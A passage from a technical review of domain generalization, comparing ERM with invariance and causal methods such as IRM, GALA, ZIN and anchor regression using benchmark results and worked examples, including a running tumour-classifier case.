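Some robust training methods reduced the *shift gap*, the difference between a model's accuracy in the old domains and in the new one, but they also lowered accuracy in the old domains. A small gap is of little use by itself. A model that chose between two labels by coin toss would have no gap, because it would be right about half the time in every domain.

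*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large comparison. It compares ERM with eight specialised methods across 7,402 trained networks, using models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. IRM and V-REx were not among the eight, so the study tests the general claim that ERM is hard to beat, not causal invariance in particular. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last column is for a model trained on the new domain itself.

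| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in an unfamiliar kitchen (video, sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters (video, sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults at a new speed (vibration, sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Positive or negative opinion (video, sound, text) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which fits the second and fourth rows but hardly fits the gains of 8 points on motor faults and 5 in the kitchens. However, the third column shows the best method for each task, and nobody could know in advance which method that would be. MBCD, the best method in the kitchens, came last on motor faults, slightly below ERM.

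A method called MOOSA beat ERM on all four tasks, which makes it the best counterexample to the sceptics here. But when Dong and colleagues replaced the video and sound networks with transformers, MOOSA scored about a point below ERM on both action tasks, and the best method's lead over ERM in the kitchens shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7.

The same study supports the advice to collect more varied data. Training with ERM on all the other domains instead of just one raised accuracy by 8.5 points in the kitchens, 7.4 on the human, animal and cartoon actions, and 27.3 on motor faults. The best change of method added 5.1, 2.0 and 8.3 points, respectively. Adding a domain normally adds examples too, so these figures don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

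### Accuracy on the line

If a model's accuracy on familiar data largely determined its accuracy on unfamiliar data, there would be little need for special methods. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how often this is the case. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules and random forests to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in the new domain against its accuracy in the old one. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

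**Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy) + b.**

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, and a and b are constants for a given pair of domains. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84.1% in-domain accuracy is at 1 on the stretched scale, so its OOD accuracy is at 0.5, or 69.1%. A model with 97.7% in-domain accuracy is at 2, so its OOD accuracy is at 1.5, or 93.3%.

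The table shows how well a line fits in several cases. R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Old and new data | R² |
|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a newer collection of the same kind | 0.997 |
| Satellite images and the worst-performing region in later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras and new cameras, pretrained models | 0.88 |
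| Wildlife cameras and new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.54 |
| Small photographs and the same with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training examples from the same domain moved its accuracy in the old and new domains along the same line. Gardner and colleagues found a similar trend in tabular data, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two accuracies, though part of this correlation must arise because some tasks are easier than others in every domain.

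Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple model. Suppose the features of the two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier that weights the features by a vector θ of length 1 has accuracy Φ(θ · μ/σ). In the new domain, the centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Then

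**Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(θ · Δ)/(γσ).**

With thousands of features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero and all the classifiers lie near one line with slope α/γ. The argument fails if the shift is related to what the model has learned. On the coloured digits, the shift affects the cue used by the rule that is most accurate on the training data, so higher accuracy before the shift goes with lower accuracy after it.

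Where the line holds, an engineer can pick the model with the best in-domain accuracy, and any ordinary improvement to the model will also help in the new domain. A special method is worth using for robustness only if its models lie above the line, which Taori and colleagues measure as effective robustness. Earlier studies had found little benefit from such methods on ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images.

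The hospital data are an important exception. Among models that were right on about 95% of tumour patches from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Strong augmentation reduced it considerably, which fits the tumour classifier's gains from colour changes. Miller and colleagues reject the conclusion that researchers should work only on in-domain accuracy.

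### What large-scale pretraining changes

Most of these comparisons used networks that are small by current standards. Pretraining on a large collection of other data usually raises accuracy in both old and new domains, but it does not always make a model more robust than its in-domain accuracy would predict. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on each task. On the satellite images, these networks were more accurate but fell on the same line relating old-domain to new-domain accuracy as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife camera images, they followed a different line. One conjecture is that ImageNet has more varied viewpoints than the camera images, which would help with a new camera angle but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

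Models can also classify pictures without training on the task. CLIP, for example, matches a picture with written descriptions of the possible answers. Dong and colleagues tested CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, a newer vision-language model, in this way. The largest CLIP model scored 91.1% on the actions of humans, animals and cartoon characters, about 20 points above the best method trained on the task and almost level with a smaller network trained on the new domain itself. In the kitchens, however, the better of the two Qwen models scored 39.7% and the best CLIP model 33.0%, while ERM scored 59.8%.

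Cartoons and animals are common on the web, so the first task may not have been much of a shift for CLIP. Close-up views of hands working in a kitchen are rarer, and training on that task was still necessary. Newer models may well do better on the kitchen task, but that would not show whether invariance helps, since they too may have been trained on similar data.

Strong pretrained features also leave less for any special method to improve. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests a method that does the opposite of invariance by giving the classifier extra information about the domain, such as whether the picture is a sketch. On PACS, with features from CLIP and from the DINO family of image models, this usually beat ERM on the pooled data, but the improvement was marginal or absent for the largest models. With one pretrained model, the method averaged 98.6% accuracy, which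 leaves much less room for improvement than the 85.7% that ERM reached in DomainBed.

### Predicting from causes alone

IRM can fail because it doesn't find the causal features, so its failure doesn't prove that those features are useless. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by choosing the causal features by hand. They used 16 tasks with tabular data about people, patients or colleges, 14 of them from TableShift, including predicting income, unemployment, voting and death in hospital. The columns have clear meanings, so they could consult published studies, official guidance and a medical practitioner about which ones cause the outcome.

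They sorted the features as follows:

- A *causal* feature almost certainly influences the outcome, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The *arguably causal* set contains all the causal features, those with influence in both directions, and those that plausibly but not certainly influence the outcome.
- For an *anti-causal* feature, the outcome almost certainly influences the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue for.

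In the diabetes task, a model predicts whether a person has a diagnosis of diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. The 25 features divide like this:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, having ever smoked regularly, sex, marital status |
| Other arguably causal | 13 | Body mass index, diet, exercise, alcohol, income |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, past stroke, health insurance |
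| Neither | 2 | State, year of the survey |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight, so body mass index is only arguably causal. Health insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured. That link might be weaker in a group with less access to insurance, so an advocate of invariance would expect a model without this feature to do better in new groups.

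#### Training and tuning

For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained separate models on the causal features, the arguably causal features and all features. They used 12 algorithms on tasks with one training domain and 23 on tasks with several. The algorithms included gradient-boosted trees, neural networks designed for tables, and five kinds of causal method, among them IRM and risk extrapolation. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each feature set and kept the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They trained 42,000 models for the main results.

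#### Results

In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all features had the highest accuracy, in both the old domains and the new one. Those trained on the arguably causal features came second, and those trained on the causal features came last. Nastl and Hardt note that this holds "up to error bars", so for any single task we can safely conclude only that using all features was at least as good.

Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. The drop from old domains to new was significantly smaller with all features in 7 of the 16 tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting death in hospital, where the model achieved this by giving nearly everyone the more common answer. In 7 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. The arguably causal features did better, with a drop indistinguishable from that of all features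 in 15 tasks.

Five tasks had features that were clearly anti-causal, meaning they were effects of the outcome. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant answer in the old domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved OOD accuracy in all five tasks. This is surprising if one expects anti-causal features to be the unreliable part of the data.

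Eight tasks had enough training domains for the causal methods. None of these methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features, and their accuracy typically fell between that of those models and that of standard models trained on the causal features. The causal methods may have found a similar set of features, or they may simply have predicted poorly.

Algorithms that search for causes automatically did no better. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. For diabetes, two other well-known algorithms each returned a single cause, high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt regard as an effect of the disease.

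#### Could the sorting be wrong?

Experts can easily misjudge whether a feature is causal, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 460,000 models, most of them to check whether such mistakes would change their results. With one exception, removing a single feature from the causal set did not make it better than the full set of features. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks, and in 13 of those tasks no subset significantly beat the full set.

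The exception in both checks was the task of predicting whether a pupil in an online learning program answers a question correctly, where the new domain is a different group of schools. Leaving out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy at the new schools, so ERM on all features is not always the best choice. But the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, and causal theory recommends keeping it.

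#### What the theory still allows

Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict the theory. The theory's guarantee is about worst-case performance, and it requires that the data include all the direct causes and that the new domain differ only through interventions on the features. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold in tabular datasets like theirs. Causal relationships can change from place to place. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee, but they improved it much less in California.

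In their simulations, too, using all features was best unless the shift was strong and affected only the effects of the outcome, in which case causal features did better. They argue that it is now up to advocates of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods succeed.

They suggest two medical cases as places to look. The first comes from a project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this link could classify asthma patients as low-risk and recommend treatment at home, without the care that had protected them. In the second case, the information system behind a hospital database changed in 2008, and models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate. But models stayed surprisingly accurate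 when experts had first grouped the different measurements of the same bodily quantity. If those groups reflect real causes, this would be some evidence for causal modelling.

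## Whether data can reveal which features are invariant

Nastl and Hardt sorted their features by hand, but nobody can do that for the pixels of a tissue image, so advocates of invariance have to learn from the training data which features are invariant. Their first disagreement with the sceptics is over whether this is possible, and some of the answers are mathematical.

Two error rates can describe each domain. In a domain labelled (0.25, 0.10), the invariant feature indicates the wrong label 25% of the time and the variant feature does so 10% of the time. For the coloured digits, the training domains are (0.25, 0.10) and (0.25, 0.20), and the test domain is (0.25, 0.90).

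### How many domains IRM needs

IRM looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. With few domains, a combination of variant features can pass this test by chance. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many domains would rule this out.

In their model, the features of the two classes are normally distributed around opposite centres. The centre of the invariant features is the same in every domain, while the centre of the variant features differs between domains. Suppose there are unlimited examples, everything is linear and there are d variant features. With more than d training domains, barring coincidences, any useful solution that meets IRM's requirement ignores the variant features. With d or fewer domains, IRM's best solution uses the variant features if their centres in those domains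 are linearly independent.

This example has two variant features, each with variance 1. The table gives their centres for one class, and the centres for the other class have the opposite signs.

| Domain | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Second training domain | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| New domain | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

Neither feature is stable by itself, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both training domains, so it passes IRM's test. The sum also predicts the label with 92% accuracy in those domains. If the only invariant feature has a centre of 1 and a variance of 1, its accuracy is 84%. IRM's best solution combines that feature with the sum and reaches 96% accuracy in training, but only 28% in the new domain. A third training domain would expose the problem if its centres were 0.5 and 0.5, because they add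 up to 1 rather than 2, but not if its centres were 1 and 1.

Real images probably have far more variant features than domains. An experiment on PACS uses three training domains, so even in the linear case the guarantee would cover only two variant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the same limits apply to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on differences in risk.

With nonlinear representations, having more than d training domains no longer guarantees success, because a network can use different features in different regions. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that uses only the invariant features near the training data and all the features everywhere else. In many dimensions, nearly all of a domain's examples lie inside a ball around its centre. With 100 variant features of variance 1, for instance, a ball of radius 14 excludes at most about 4 examples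 in a million. Only the excluded examples contribute to IRM's penalty, so the penalty is almost zero. But if a new domain's centre is far enough from all the training centres, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls, where the network uses all the features, as an ERM model would. If the variant features' link to the label has reversed strongly enough, the network's error rate can exceed 97%.

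This result shows that IRM's objective can't distinguish such a network from a good one, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also point out that the construction relies on domains that barely overlap. It would not work on the coloured digits, where red and green occur in every domain, so a network can't tell from an image's colour which domain it comes from.

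### A variant predictor that passes the test

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure on a task just like the coloured digits. It concerns the practical version of IRM, which fixes the classifier at the number 1 and checks whether rescaling the model's output would lower the loss. If the labels are 1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error, a model passes this check in a domain when

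**average of (output − label) · output = 0.**

This is only one equation per domain, and a model can satisfy it with errors that cancel out. Suppose the training domains are (0.10, 0.20) and (0.10, 0.25), and the test domain is (0.10, 0.90). When shape and colour disagree, each model in the table predicts the label indicated by shape, but the models differ in confidence. The middle columns give the size of the output.

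| Model | Output when cues agree | Output when they disagree | Loss in training domains | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the first training domain, the correct outputs would be about 0.95 when the cues agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The IRM model's output is slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second, and no single rescaling corrects both. The same happens in the second domain. The model passes the test in both domains and has a lower training loss than the shape-only model, so the practical version of IRM selects it, even though it relies more on colour than ERM's model does.

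More domains of this kind would not help. The average of output² and the average of label · output are both linear in colour's error rate, so if they are equal at two error rates, they are equal at all of them. The variant model therefore passes in every possible domain, and it has the lowest training loss whenever colour's average error rate in training is below about 28%. With the original rates of (0.25, 0.10) and (0.25, 0.20), the practical version does select the shape-only model.

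All three models in this example are right 90% of the time in every domain, so the harm is to their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits with these error rates, IRM had about the same test loss as ERM and lost the clear advantage it had shown on the original version.

Even the full version of IRM, without the simplified check, requires an assumption about unseen domains. Kamath and colleagues describe the domains by a setting, such as colour's error rate. If all the probabilities are analytic functions of this setting (smooth functions whose values over any small range determine their values everywhere), two training domains are almost always enough to identify the predictors that are invariant in all domains. This result covers features and labels with finitely many values. Continuity alone is not enough, because a relation could stay constant across infinitely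 many training domains and begin to change just beyond them.

### Inventing domains

Domain labels are often expensive or unavailable, particularly for graphs such as molecules. Researchers have tried to replace them by inventing new domains or by inferring the original ones from the pooled data. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) examined both approaches on graphs made of an invariant motif and a spurious base.

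Take the domains (0.25, 0.10) and (0.25, 0.20), now with the motif's error rate first and the base's second. Pooled in equal amounts, they look like one domain, (0.25, 0.15). DIR and GREA, which keep one part of each graph and swap in the other part from a different graph, then generate an additional domain. Its error rates depend on which part they keep:

| Data | Motif's error rate | Base's error rate |
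|---|---|---|
| Pooled training data | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Invented domain, motif kept | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Invented domain, base kept | 0.50 | 0.15 |

If the method wrongly treats the base as the invariant part, it erases the motif's true signal in the invented domain and preserves the base's false one. Comparing that domain with the pooled data would then reinforce the mistake, because the base has an error rate of 0.15 in both and so looks invariant, while the motif's error rate changes from 0.25 to 0.50. If the method starts with the correct split, the same comparison supports the correct answer. Recombination therefore tends to confirm whatever split the method started with, and here it is more likely to start with the base because the base predicts the pooled labels better.

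Even the original domains may not be enough to identify the invariant part. If both had been (0.25, 0.15), neither part's relation to the label would have changed between them, and perfect domain labels would not have distinguished the two parts. Chen and colleagues therefore require *variation sufficiency*, meaning that for every spurious part, at least two training domains must differ in how that part relates to the label, while the invariant part's relation stays the same.

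### Inferring domains

Variation sufficiency doesn't guarantee that the domains can be recovered after pooling. For example, take the domains (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), where the first number is how often the motif indicates the wrong label and the second is how often the base does. With domain labels, the motif is easy to identify as the stable part because its error rate is the same in both domains. Without them, the pooled data look like (0.2, 0.2). Both parts indicate the right label in 64% of the graphs, only the motif does in 16%, only the base does in 16%, and neither does in 4%.

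Swapping the words "motif" and "base" leaves this description unchanged. The data could equally have come from the domains (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2), where the base is the invariant part. Any algorithm given only the pooled graphs and labels must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them, even with more data or a better network.

Chen and colleagues exclude such cases with a second assumption, *variation consistency*. As they write it formally, the two parts need only differ in how strongly they are related to the label, but their explanation also requires the same part to be more strongly related in every training domain. The example violates this because the base is stronger than the motif in the first domain and weaker in the second. When the order is the same in every domain, pooling the domains preserves it.

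### GALA

Their method, GALA, uses the mistakes of an ordinary model in place of domain labels:

1. Train an assistant model on the pooled graphs with ERM.
2. Divide the graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network to select a subgraph from each graph. Reward it when the selected subgraphs are similar for two graphs with the same label but from different sets. Penalise it when they are similar for graphs with different labels to which the assistant gave the same answer.
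4. Predict the label from the selected subgraph alone.

With pooled rates of (0.25, 0.15), the most accurate assistant predicts the label from the base. The base then gives the correct label for every graph in the first set and the wrong label for every graph in the second, while the motif gives the correct label for 75% of the graphs in each. Because only the motif has the same relation to the label in both sets, the second network learns to select it.

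Chen and colleagues prove that GALA finds the invariant part if the two assumptions hold and the split meets a further condition. Within a class, the spurious parts in one set must carry no information about those in the other. This condition makes the assistant's mistakes an adequate substitute for domain labels.

The tests of GALA covered 12 datasets, four of which contained artificial graphs with three classes. The table's column headings show how strongly the motif and the base are related to the label, and the entries are accuracies in per cent on graphs with a shift. MoleOOD and GIL infer domains. CIGA, an earlier method, makes the subgraphs selected within a class similar but has no assistant model.

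| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| ERM with subgraph selection | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| MoleOOD | 49.9 | 49.9 | 38.5 | 34.8 |
| GIL | 83.5 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |

When the motif is the stronger cue, selecting a subgraph is enough, and inventing or inferring domains adds nothing. When the base is the stronger cue, GREA, MoleOOD and GIL do about as badly as ERM or worse, and only GALA does well.

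Six of the other eight datasets came from DrugOOD, a benchmark for predicting how strongly drugs bind to their targets. One of the remaining two consisted of coloured digits converted into graphs, and the other of sentences. GALA scored highest on all eight, averaging 73.6 against 65.8 for ERM. Most of this lead comes from the coloured digits, which resemble the example that motivated GALA. It scored 68.9 on them and ERM scored 21.6. On the other seven datasets, GALA beat ERM by 2.2 points on average and the best competing method by 0.9, which is often less than the variation between runs.

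### An example the two assumptions don't exclude

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *ZIN* that pooled data alone can't identify invariant features. They proved that for practically any such dataset, a different causal model with different invariant features would produce exactly the same data.

Their example uses the pooled error rates of the coloured digits, 25% for shape and 15% for colour. In one explanation, shape is invariant with an error rate of 25%, and colour's error rate is 10% in one domain and 20% in the other. In the other explanation, colour is invariant with an error rate of 15%, and shape's error rate is 20% in one domain and 30% in the other.

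Chen and colleagues say that variation consistency resolves this example, but it does not appear to. In both stories, colour is the stronger cue in both domains and the spurious cue varies between domains, so both stories satisfy the two assumptions. An ideal assistant would follow colour in both, and GALA would therefore select shape in both, which is wrong in the second story. Only the guarantee's condition on the split rules out this failure, and nobody can check that condition without knowing which cue is spurious. Chen and colleagues argue that a real assistant learns both cues when the invariant one is stronger. The first two columns of the table support this, but ERM with subgraph selection did about as well there.

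Lin and colleagues built both versions of the coloured digits and tested methods on them. EIIL, like GALA, begins with an ERM model that is supposed to rely on the misleading cue, and uses that model to infer the domains. The table gives test accuracy after the misleading cue was reversed.

| Method | Uses domain labels | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
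| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matched IRM on the usual version without domain labels. The second version shows that EIIL could identify the invariant feature only under the assumption that the easier cue is the false one.

### Additional information about each example

Domain labels are not the only way to distinguish such stories. Photographs often come with a date or a location, and Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses this kind of auxiliary information to divide the data into domains. One network proposes a division based only on the auxiliary information, and another learns the features and a shared classifier. The penalty is

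**sum over proposed domains of: loss of the shared classifier − loss of the best classifier for that domain.**

The first network is trained to maximize this penalty, so training pushes it toward the division in which the current features are least stable. The second network is trained to keep the penalty small, which it can do by dropping those features.

ZIN identifies the invariant features if the auxiliary information meets two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

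- Once the invariant features are known, the auxiliary information reveals nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on the auxiliary information changes that feature's relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are also necessary for their method, ZIN. If the first fails, ZIN can drop an invariant feature, and if the second fails, it can keep a spurious one. Neither the label nor a direct cause or effect of it can serve as auxiliary information, because each fails the first condition. Splitting the data by label, for example, would put all the tumours in one domain and all the healthy tissue in another, and no feature would have the same relation to the label in both.

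ZIN did well at predicting house prices when trained on houses built before 1950 and tested on later ones, with the year of construction as auxiliary information. In the worst test period, its squared error was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ERM and 0.68 for IRM, which used ten-year periods as domains.

In two other experiments, ZIN's accuracy depended heavily on the auxiliary information it received. On portraits where smiling was correlated with gender, ZIN had no gender labels, only annotations such as "young" or "eyeglasses". Its accuracy in the worst test case was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0%, but it received domains based on gender. On satellite data from Africa, after training on data from elsewhere, ERM scored 58.3%, while ZIN scored 66.1% with location as the auxiliary information and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute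 ZIN's lower score with climate to a violation of the first condition, because climate directly helps to predict land cover. EIIL scored 64.8% without any auxiliary information, so its assumption about the easier cue probably suited this task.

### Invariant features that are too hard to find

Even when the domains have labels and differ enough to identify the invariant features in principle, finding those features could take an impractical amount of computation. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct tasks with two or more domains where a moderate number of examples is enough to determine the invariant features. An exhaustive search finds them, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the task. Any fast algorithm that came close to finding them would also solve another search problem, which the researchers assume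 to be hard.

The assumption is unproved. It resembles the belief that no fast algorithm can find a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it follows from that belief. The difficulty in their construction has little to do with spurious correlation. A simple comparison of the domains reveals the one feature whose link to the label changes. Finding the useful combination among all the other features is hard, and would be just as hard with a single domain. The result therefore shows that identifiable features can be infeasible to find, but not that this is common in practice.

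Their statistical results are of more practical use. In a linear model where the label influences the spurious features with a different strength in each domain, they give a general condition for identifying the invariant part. It requires at least one more domain than there are spurious dimensions, the same count that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for linear IRM. Fewer can suffice if the spurious features vary in a simpler pattern. If the strengths don't vary at all, no amount of data is enough. Otherwise, when the domains differ in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

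**1 / (number of domains × γ²),**

where γ measures how much the spurious features' link to the label varies between domains. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples, so a few very different hospitals can be more informative than many similar ones.

Simulations were consistent with this. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that the program identified from 20% to 100%. In the standard setting, 4 of the 20 features are invariant, so random selection would achieve 20%. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

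On the coloured digits, more diverse training domains raised IRM's accuracy on the worst group from 61% to 84%. But they also raised ERM's from 54% to 76%, so most of the benefit didn't require an invariance method. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much the correlation between each learned feature and the label changes between domains. If the changes are small, data from more varied domains is usually more useful than more data from similar ones.

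### The knowledge that data can't supply

The tumour team knows which hospital each slide came from, so it has domain labels. To trust an invariance method, it must also know that the hospital affects the diagnosis only through the tissue. This would be false if the pathologists at one hospital applied a stricter definition of cancer. The same tissue would then get different labels at different hospitals, and an invariance method might discard the features that show the disease. The team can't determine from statistics alone whether the definition differs or the tissue features are misleading, so it has to ask the pathologists.

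The team also needs a reason to think the next hospital will differ from the training hospitals in the same ways that they differ from each other. If every training hospital uses the same brand of scanner, the scanner's characteristics look as stable in the data as the shapes of the cells, though an engineer who knows how scanners work would still distrust those characteristics.

Without the hospital names, the team would have to rely on a guess about the cues, such as that the misleading one is stronger or easier to learn. That guess is plausible for stain colour but less so for subtle differences between groups of patients.

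## When invariant features predict better than all features

Even if the tumour team knows exactly which features are invariant, it still has to decide whether to use only those. The mathematical argument for doing so applies to the worst possible new domain. In a more ordinary domain, the team may predict better if it also uses other features.

### The worst-case guarantee

Let C be the direct causes of a label Y, and X all the other features. The *causal predictor* gives the average of Y for each value of C. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite a proof by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2018) that no other predictor has a lower value of

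**the maximum, over all permitted domains, of the average of (Y − prediction)².**

The guarantee has four conditions:

- C contains all the direct causes, and no hidden variable influences both the features and the label.
- Y's own mechanism is the same in every domain.
- The noise in Y is simply added to the effect of the causes.
- The other mechanisms may change in any way and by any amount.

Because of the last condition, using X does not help. The permitted domains include one where huge random numbers replace X, and any predictor that relies on X has a very large error there. The causal predictor's average squared error is the variance of the noise in Y, which is the same in every domain.

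Real shifts are usually milder. A hospital's new scanner changes its images without randomizing them, so features that don't cause the label may still help predict it. Christiansen and colleagues (2022) and Rothenhäusler and colleagues (2021) showed that other predictors can outperform the causal one when shifts are limited in strength. The first condition is also hard to meet, since few datasets record every cause of the outcome.

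### A proxy for a hidden cause

Zuo and Wang use a small model to show what happens when a cause is missing:

**Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.**

C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, suppose Y is the length of a patient's hospital stay, C₂ is the patient's age, and C₁ is the severity of the illness, which nobody has measured. X is a laboratory result that rises with severity and falls with age. The result has no effect on the length of stay, but it carries information about severity, so it is a *proxy feature*.

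The best prediction from age alone is C₂. Its error consists of C₁ and the noise in Y, so the average squared error is 2.

Adding the two observed features gives X + C₂ = C₁ + laboratory noise, a noisy reading of severity. Half of its variance is noise, so the best estimate of C₁ is half the reading, and the best prediction of Y is C₂ + ½(X + C₂). The squared error is 1.5, with ¼ from severity, ¼ from laboratory noise and 1 from the noise in Y.

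Suppose a new hospital has less accurate equipment, which adds noise of variance δ² to X. Half of that noise enters the prediction, so the error becomes 1.5 + δ²/4. Once δ² exceeds 2, so that the variance of the laboratory noise has more than tripled, the prediction would be more accurate without the laboratory result.

Other changes have different effects. The table gives the squared error of both predictors, fitted on the original data.

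| Change at the new hospital | Age alone | Age and laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average severity rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Ages vary more | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 2 in the laboratory result | 2 | 2 |
| Noise of variance 8 in the laboratory result | 2 | 3.5 |

The second row weakens the case for causal features the most. Age is a cause of Y, and the mechanism behind Y hasn't changed, but patients of any given age now stay longer because they are sicker, so the relation between age and length of stay is not invariant. The laboratory result rises with severity and corrects half of the resulting error. If average severity rises by m and the laboratory also becomes noisier, using the laboratory result worsens predictions only when δ² exceeds 2 + 3m².

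Methods that search for invariant features do badly here. If average severity differs between the training hospitals, length of stay has no stable relation to age, the laboratory result, or the two together. A strict search therefore rejects all three options and leaves only a constant prediction, which is worse than predicting from age alone.

### Anchor regression

The analyst doesn't have to choose between ignoring the laboratory result and trusting it fully. Suppose the prediction is C₂ + b(X + C₂), where b is the weight on the severity reading. With extra laboratory noise of variance δ², the squared error is

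**1 + (1 − b)² + b²(1 + δ²),**

which is lowest at b = 1/(2 + δ²). For δ² = 4, the best weight is 1/6 and the error is about 1.83, compared with 2 for ignoring the result and 2.5 for keeping the original weight of ½. If the extra noise never appears, the smaller weight costs a little, with an error of 1.72 instead of 1.5.

The same weight, 1/6, also gives the smallest worst-case error when the extra variance can be anything from 0 to 4. As that upper limit rises, the best weight approaches zero and the prediction approaches C₂. So for this kind of shift, ignoring the proxy amounts to preparing for unlimited noise.

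*Anchor regression*, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced, finds compromises of this kind from data. It uses *anchors*, external variables that are related to the shifts, such as the name of the hospital. With domain names as anchors, it minimises

**average of (error − mean error in its domain)² + γ · average of (mean error in its domain)².**

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least-squares regression. A higher γ penalises a model more for predicting too high in one domain and too low in another.

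Suppose two training hospitals have equally many patients, and one's laboratory reads 1 unit too high while the other's reads 1 unit too low. A weight of b on the laboratory reading produces mean errors of −b and b, and the objective is lowest at b = 1/(2 + γ). The weight is 1/3 for ordinary regression (γ = 1) and 1/6 for γ = 4. In linear models, the fitted model has the lowest worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those in training and up to √γ times as large. Choosing γ = 4 therefore minimizes the worst-case error across laboratories that read up to 2 units too high or too low.

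Anchor regression still requires the user to choose γ, which means guessing how much more the next hospital will differ from the training hospitals than they differ from each other. It also can't protect against shifts in directions that never occurred in training.

### Deciding from unlabelled data

A new hospital's unlabelled records may show whether a proxy is still reliable. Zuo and Wang's method, *environment-adaptive covariate selection* (EACS), learns to make this judgment:

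1. Train one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. In each training domain, measure every predictor's error and summarise the features, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Learn a rule, such as a decision tree, that picks a predictor from the summary.
4. In a new domain, calculate the summary from unlabelled data and use the predictor that the rule picks.

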